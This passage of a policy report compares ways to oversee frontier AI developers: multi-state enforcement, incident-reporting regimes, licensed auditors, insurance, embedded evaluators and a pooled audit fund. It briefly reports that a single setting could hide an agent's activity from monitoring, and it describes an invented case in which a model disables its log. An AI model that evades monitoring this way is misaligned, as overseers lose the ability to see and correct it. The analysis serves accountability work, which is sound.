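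The attorneys general of California and Delaware coordinated more loosely over OpenAI's plan to restructure its business. OpenAI is based in California and incorporated in Delaware, so each had authority over the non-profit that controls it. They wrote to the company together in September 2025 to raise concerns about safety, and on 28 October both let the plan go ahead on conditions. Delaware published a statement of no objection and California a memorandum of understanding. The public learned what OpenAI had promised, including that a safety committee could halt the release of a model, but much less about the evidence behind those promises. The joint letter shows that the two offices were talking, but not how much of their files they exchanged or whether either got something from OpenAI that the other could not.

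When two authorities each have a veto, a company has a reason to satisfy the stricter one. Banks apparently did this when state and federal examiners both visited in the same year. OpenAI could not have restructured by satisfying only the more lenient attorney general.

In January 2026, users were getting Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexualised images of real people, including children. Within about six weeks, Britain's communications regulator, California's attorney general, the European Commission, and the British and Irish data protection authorities had opened investigations, and Canada's privacy commissioner had widened an existing one. These inquiries ran in parallel, each under its own law. The British communications regulator asked about illegal content, the Commission about whether the platform X had assessed its risks, and the data protection authorities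 about the use of people's personal data.

The regulators asked different enough questions that their inquiries could produce more than copies of the same information. At the outset, though, they mostly made public which laws they thought xAI or X might have broken. The best-known figure for the scale of the problem, about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, was an estimate by a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which could sample the images because Grok had posted them in public. X restricted the feature in mid-January, but this was a change to the product rather than a disclosure, and it can't be credited to any one regulator because several were already pressing X.

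None of the three cases settles the matter, because none shows a company giving several authorities a document or an answer that it had refused to give to a single authority.

### One federal regime or several overlapping ones

The Trump administration wants a light national law that would override state laws on AI. It has pursued this through an executive order in December 2025, which set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and legislative proposals in March 2026, according to CSIS. Some Democrats also prefer federal rules. Ro Khanna, a congressman from California, told Mission Local that he did not regret opposing the state's first, stricter AI safety bill, because he thinks it is better to regulate at the federal level.

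The obvious complaint about reporting to several authorities is that it duplicates work. In the ambulance case, the developer's lawyers would have to apply four definitions and track six dates during an emergency, perhaps with help from the engineers trying to find the cause. A single national body could also spot patterns that scattered authorities miss. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reports that the Future Society, a non-profit, called for a single federal database of AI incidents, modelled on those for aviation and medical devices. A June 2026 bill in the House of Representatives would require developers to report dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026)).

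The complaint that these duties conflict is weaker, at least for incident reports. A developer can obey all the rules in the table by meeting the earliest deadline and later supplying the fullest account. This takes staff time, but none of the laws in the table forbids what another requires. States can also reduce the work by copying each other's rules. Before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, MultiState (2025) suggested that aligning it with SB 53 would help answer the criticism that states were creating a "patchwork".

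A better argument for a single regime is that developers could report to it more candidly. Hoefer points out that an honest account of what failed and what the engineers knew at the time is as useful to a prosecutor or a plaintiff as to anyone trying to prevent the next accident. GovAI therefore proposes testing "safe harbour" arrangements that would protect companies which report early. Such an arrangement needs either a single authority or an agreement among all of them. Otherwise, a federal agency might agree not to penalise a developer for what it admitted, but a state attorney general could still do so, and the developer would write its report with the least forgiving reader in mind.

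A single regime, however, carries the risk of a passive regulator, and 2026 gave several examples. California decided that the Hugging Face hack was not reportable. If Congress had already adopted SB 53's threshold nationwide and overridden everything else, no AI incident law in the United States would have required a report of the hack. Federal policy has been even less steady, moving from no general reporting duty in September to a declared obligation in October and, if Emergent's account is right, back to a voluntary scheme in November. Under a single regime, each of these changes would have applied to the whole country, with no state law to fall back on.

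The federal government's testers may not be independent enough to do the job alone either. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the Commerce Department's testing centre, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were reporting informally to a White House office. Political direction can make an agency more forceful, but it also means that a single change of mind at the White House could determine how much every developer has to disclose.

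State laws also produce evidence about which rules work. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put SB 53 into practice, argues that California's experience can inform federal policy, and CSIS also calls the states test beds. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Governor Gavin Newsom defended the law partly on the grounds that there was no comprehensive federal framework. That defence would be much weaker if Congress passed a strong law. The California Legislature accepted the case for uniformity within the state, since SB 53 overrides any rules that cities and counties might adopt on catastrophic risk from frontier developers.

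Even under an all-federal American system, large developers would still report to two authorities, because no American law can remove the powers of the EU's AI Office. The AI Office currently asks for the fuller report, so American officials and the American public would depend on what it chose to pass on.

SB 53 already allows a compromise in which California's Office of Emergency Services accepts a federal reporting standard in place of its own, so that a developer files only once, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. The federal standard must be at least about as strict as the state's. October's instruction would probably not qualify, because it states no penalty and does not define the required content. A federal law with a firm deadline and a root-cause report would easily qualify, and California could still investigate if the federal government did not act on the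 reports it received.

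## Proposals for licensed, pooled and embedded AI audits

Incident laws cover only what a developer notices and records. Lawmakers and researchers have therefore proposed that auditors look inside the company. They disagree about who should choose the auditor, who should pay, who should read the findings and whether the developer may refuse. Several American bills would let the developer choose its auditor, an arrangement that made auditors lenient in the laboratory experiments described earlier.

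### Licensed auditors that compete for clients

The best-known design is the "regulatory market" that Clark and Hadfield proposed in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). A government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits. Each AI developer buys regulation from one of them. The regulators compete for this business, but not on how well they achieve the public's goals, because the government is responsible for ensuring that they all do.

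New York's emissions garages worked under similar rules but still competed by passing more cars. A government can stop auditors from competing on leniency only if it can measure leniency, which is harder to do for AI audits than for car inspections.

According to the summary of their case in AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, supporters say agencies need help because officials understand frontier AI less well than developers do, and rules written in advance cannot keep up with it. They also argue that private verifiers are closer to the technology and that competition gives them a reason to improve. Fathom, a non-profit that has turned the idea into model legislation, adds that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work fails in practice.

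The history of insurance ratings supports part of this argument, since S&P won clients with a stricter rating. But an AI developer's customers may care less about strictness than an insurer's do. Dean Ball, another supporter, compares private AI governance to bank supervision. That comparison also points to a risk, because banks that switched supervisors got better ratings and then failed more often than other banks with the same rating.

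The most ambitious version is the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 (Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). OpenAI has endorsed the bill's third-party reviews (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

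The bill has two tiers. According to PolicyRisk, a "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. Large developers would need an annual independent audit of whether they had followed their own safety framework, according to BillTrack50. Very large ones would also have to retain a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO). According to a 2026 summary from the office of Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, the IVO would continuously assess whether the developer's framework and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

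An annual audit could therefore find that a company had fully complied with a weak plan, whereas an IVO would have to judge the plan itself. The IVO would report to federal overseers, so the developer could not keep an unfavorable finding from them. The bill would also let state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports and enforce penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A month's delay could cost about $30 million, compared with California's current maximum of $1 million per violation.

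States have tried other versions. Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 that lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs in a multi-year pilot. An IVO's certificate would help a company in court but not fully protect it. California's SB 813, which failed, would have gone further by shielding certified developers from some lawsuits. Virginia has ordered a study of the model. A bill in the New York State Senate would require each large developer to hire its own verifier every year. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, note that Illinois's SB 315 likewise requires large developers to retain an outside auditor annually.

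In Bouvard and Levy's model, a lax certifier loses business because good sellers leave and its certificate becomes worthless. But if a statute gives holders of any approved certificate some protection in court, even a lax certifier's certificate keeps much of its value.

When there are several verifiers, a company that one refuses can try another. Requiring companies to report every refusal to the state would remove much of the advantage of doing so.

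### Making insurers do the checking

The same AI Frontiers essay, republished by the Institute for Law & AI, objects that developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. It instead proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that whoever assesses the risk could lose money if they assess it badly.

Insurers have a financial reason to look for faults. Suppose an insurer charges a developer $25 million a year, expecting a 1% chance of a $2 billion claim. Its average loss is $20 million a year, which leaves a small profit. If it has missed a fault that raises the chance to 3%, its average loss is $60 million. The developer can still shop for a lenient insurer, but that insurer will have to pay any claims caused by faults it misses. Insurers can also usually refuse to pay if a customer concealed an important fact, which gives the developer a reason to volunteer bad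 news.

The incentive is weaker for the largest harms because insurers cap what they will pay. Suppose a policy covers $1 billion and a disaster would cost $100 billion. A $20 million inspection that cuts the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5% is worth $500 million to the public but only $5 million to the insurer, so the insurer would not pay for it. Because such disasters are rare, a careless insurer can also make money for years before it learns of its mistake.

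Insurance would do less for public disclosure, because an insurer wants accurate information about its client but gains little by publishing it, and publishing might help rival insurers. Governments would also need to act first. Brundage and colleagues urge them to resolve insurers' pending requests to exclude AI risks from cover, and to require frontier companies that sell to the state to have explicit AI cover.

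### Rewarding auditors for staying alert

A government that licenses private auditors can also change what they earn. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, show that a bounty for each unsafe developer an auditor catches can defeat its own purpose. They model private regulators and AI companies using evolutionary game theory, which assumes that people and firms gradually copy whatever behaviour is most successful.

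The companies race to bring a new kind of AI to market. Suppose that winning is worth 100 to a careful company. Skipping safety work makes a company 1.5 times as fast, which raises the value of winning to 150, but carries a 50% risk of a disaster that leaves the winner with nothing. Leaving aside the cost of the safety work, two careful companies can expect 50 each. If only one skips the work, it can expect 75 and its rival nothing. If both skip it, each can expect 37.5. They would do better if both were careful, but each is tempted to skip the safety work.

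Each regulator chooses its quality before the companies act. It can invest in good staff and tools and catch some reckless companies, or save the money and catch none. If regulators stop every company they catch, a detection rate above one third in this example makes caution the better choice for a company, whatever its rival does. Companies may therefore learn to behave safely under a good regulator and recklessly under a bad one.

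The bounty fails because it pays the regulator only for catching reckless companies. If good tools cost a regulator 1 for each company it oversees and catch 80% of reckless ones, a bounty of 2 gives it an average profit of 0.6 on a company that is always reckless. But if the companies respond to the tools by becoming careful, the regulator catches nobody and loses 1 on each company. It then does better to give up the tools, and the companies become reckless again.

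Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives", under which the government pays every regulator except those that it finds have missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. If the payment is 2, a good regulator that has frightened companies into being careful earns 1. A lazy regulator overseeing the same companies misses their recklessness and earns nothing. Bova and colleagues advise against very generous payments unless the potential harm to outsiders is large, because regulators may otherwise slow down companies whose work carries little risk.

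The result depends on the companies seeing how good a regulator is, and on the government discovering what the regulator missed. If a developer hid a round of tests and nobody found out, a lazy regulator would still be paid in full. The government would therefore need its own source of information, such as incident reports or a second team that repeats part of the audit.

The model also matches companies with regulators instead of letting companies seek out a lenient one, so its results don't address the objection about developers hiring their own referees. It has 50 companies and 50 regulators, far more than there are frontier developers or qualified evaluators. Losing one important client would therefore affect a real regulator much more than one in the model.

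### What an audit can establish

Even a well-motivated auditor can certify only what it has examined. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state an assurance level, so that readers know how much the auditor took on trust. They recommend the lowest of their four levels for frontier AI generally, and the next level up as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that second level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at the whole organisation. A law that requires only "an audit" would let a developer stop at the lowest level. An auditor at that level would have little chance of noticing the omission in the partial report from the invented case.

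Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse when those conditions change. They propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an AI auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the board that oversees company auditors in the United States. Such a body could order repeat examinations, which would give the government some of the information needed for vigilant incentives.

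Auditors often ask for deeper access to a model, but they also need computing power and enough test results. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far one of these can replace another. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job with different combinations of the three. For each combination r, they recorded P(r), the best score any probe achieved.

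Combinations of access and queries with the same P(r) lie on a "level curve". If a curve includes both deep access with few queries and shallow access with many queries, an auditor can trade access for queries without losing accuracy. If extra access leaves P(r) unchanged, the auditor has no reason to bargain for it. P(r) is measured experimentally and is a lower bound, since a better probe might do more with the same resources.

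How far data and compute could substitute for access depended heavily on the task. To measure how differently a model treated two groups of people, auditors needed data and compute more than access. When they tried to detect lies by four large language models, seeing a first hidden layer (an internal stage of the model's calculation) made the crucial difference. When the lie-detecting probes faced unfamiliar kinds of lies, more compute helped, but more access did not always help.

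The task most like catching a false report was to tell whether a developer had passed on the model's real answer to a question or its answer to a different one. Access determined whether an auditor could do this, so an auditor that sees only what the developer forwards is poorly placed to notice a substitution. Goyal and colleagues tested this on small classifiers they had built themselves, so the result may not carry over to frontier systems. None of the tasks involved finding a test that the developer had never mentioned.

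These results matter for pooling because a common fund would be enough for audits that need only computing power, but for audits that need access, the auditor would also need a legal right or the developer's consent.

### Better terms for evaluators inside the company

Embedded assessments offer the deepest access currently available. Charnock and colleagues recommend stronger publication terms than those that developers signed in 2026. Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar risk work. A developer would grant further requests by default and explain any refusal. Evaluators would first focus on how the company monitors its AI agents, what it permits them to do and whether its models are trying to do what their developers intend.

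This kind of access can reveal faults that an outsider would probably not think to look for. During its first project inside Anthropic, METR found that changing a single setting could relabel an agent's activity so that the company's monitoring ignored it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face hack because the problem arose earlier in development.

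Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to stay at AI developers permanently, much as America's nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at every plant. Short visits miss a lot. For example, METR and Redwood Research spent only six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face hack and could not query the model involved. Evaluators who stay for a long time may become friendly with their hosts, so Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating them or having colleagues who work elsewhere review their findings.

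Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information, but not findings just because it disliked them, and the evaluators would say whether the removals affected their conclusions. The developer would then publish which recommendations it accepted. Quarterly reports could still come too late. In the invented case, a report at the end of April would have come four weeks after the planned release.

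Urgent warnings would need a separate channel. Charnock and colleagues would have evaluators take serious concerns first to a named senior employee and then to the board or another oversight body. In exceptional cases, evaluators could go to the government. Charnock and colleagues concede that developers may be unwilling to accept this last step while assessments are voluntary. Without it, the decision stays with the company in the cases where outside pressure would matter most.

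Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block the findings as long as the public learned that an assessment took place. More developers might then take part, but the published findings would be mostly favourable. Readers could correct for this by treating a blocked report as bad news, though the disclosure experiments described earlier suggest that many would not. They ultimately favour a guarantee that developers cannot block publication.

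More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for several evaluators at each company and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Some signatories run evaluation organisations and could gain work from this. In theory, certifiers that share a client have less reason to be strict. The letter's proposals would partly remedy this by encouraging evaluators to publish their disagreements with one another and with the company's staff.

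Evaluators disagree about what they should do with their access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and report the results publicly. Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, thinks developers' claims are still too vague for this and that evaluators should concentrate on producing and publishing new evidence.

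Cotra expects published evidence to help in ways that a verdict cannot. Companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, because social and legal obstacles make it hard for competitors to share them privately. Detailed reports would let them copy what works. Scientists outside the industry could also help set standards, and they have less to gain from moving fast than the companies' employees do. Cotra accepts that evaluators cannot publish everything. METR's own report on the hack described its methods but omitted the instructions it gave to the AI models that helped with the analysis.

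Cotra's approach does better in the invented case. An evaluator who checked only the claim of 3 failures in 200 runs would confirm it, while one who set out to learn when the model disables its log might try the test without the added warning. But checking claims would work better if developers had to make the right ones, such as a signed statement that they had disclosed every relevant test. A single log of an undisclosed round would prove that statement false.

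### Auditors whom a public body appoints

Governments seldom leave the auditing of the most dangerous technologies entirely to auditors that companies choose. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, medical software, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Public bodies did more of the auditing where the information was sensitive, checking was expensive, the risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm, and where a few companies dominated the industry.

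In aviation, public bodies play a large part in designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the security evidence, and public bodies only assess the auditors. Stein and colleagues think the riskiest AI tests should be run more like aviation audits, especially tests that require access to a model's internal workings. Private firms under public oversight could check a developer's management and security, and a public body could appoint these firms from a pool according to their expertise. Public money and industry fees would together cover the cost. A large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff.

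Stein and colleagues assumed that a regime works well when its auditors suit the risks, and did not measure whether the nine regimes worked. Their comparison therefore shows what governments tend to do, not what produces the most accurate information. The bank studies described earlier provide better evidence that the choice of overseer matters.

### A common fund with one evidence file

Publicly appointed auditors could work for several regulators at once if a common fund paid them. A law would require every frontier developer above a certain size to pay a levy into this fund. An independent body would choose a team from a list of qualified evaluators and send it to each developer for perhaps two years. The developer could object to someone with a conflict of interest but could not refuse the team.

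Cost need not be a serious obstacle. Ten evaluators at $500,000 each would cost $5 million a year, or 0.1% of revenue for a developer with annual sales of $5 billion. Finding ten people with the right skills would be harder.

The team would put its evidence in one file, including test logs, incident records and the developer's signed statement that it had disclosed every relevant test. Each participating regulator could read the file, ask further questions and reach its own conclusion under its own law. A second team would repeat a random sample of the tests, as in Gujarat, and would have time to look for tests the developer had left out. The public would receive quarterly reports with narrow redactions.

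Sharing the file would close some of the gaps between reporting laws. In the ambulance case described earlier, California and New York would have learned about the dismissed alert as soon as it entered the file, regardless of what each state's form required. European and American regulators would need an agreement like the one between Euratom and the IAEA to share a file this way. Within the United States, the FRONTIER Act's rule letting attorneys general opt in to incident reports would be a modest start.

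The table compares this design with the other proposals.

| Design | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who sees the findings | Whether the developer can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act's IVOs | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | Federal overseers | Not if it is very large, though it could probably change IVO |
| Connecticut's pilot | The developer, from up to five | The developer | Courts may see the certificate | Yes |
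| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, which the developer chooses | The developer, through its premium | Mainly the insurer | No, but it can change insurer |
| Embedded assessment on the recommended terms | The developer | Open, but payment cannot depend on the findings | The developer's leaders and, every quarter, the public | Yes, while it remains voluntary |
| Publicly appointed auditors | A public body | The public and the industry | The public body | No, if the law guarantees access |
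| Common fund with one evidence file | An independent assigning body | All large developers, through a levy | Every participating regulator, and the public in part | No |

The common fund would give developers a strong reason to capture the body that assigns evaluators, since one friendly official could influence every audit. Developers could also offer jobs to evaluators they expected to meet again. Cooling-off periods would help, as would requiring the body to publish its reasons for each assignment. The law should also fix the levy, because if developers could renegotiate it every year, they could underfund a strict programme.

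If regulators share one evidence file, a single mistake can also mislead all those that rely on it. The second team is the main protection against this. Each further independent search would add less than the one before, so a pooled system with two teams could keep much of the value of separate overseers without repeating the whole audit for each. But regulators might treat the file as a reason to cut their own staff, which would leave them less able to recognise a poor audit. Bank supervision similarly became more lenient when American agencies began to accept each other's examinations.

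A body that stored every developer's file would also be a target for theft, because it would hold many of the industry's most valuable secrets in one place. Charnock and colleagues warn that courts may be able to demand documents once a developer has shared them. Keeping each file on the developer's own premises would reduce the damage from a single theft, but the developer could then see which regulators read the file and which pages they requested, and prepare its answers before they asked questions.
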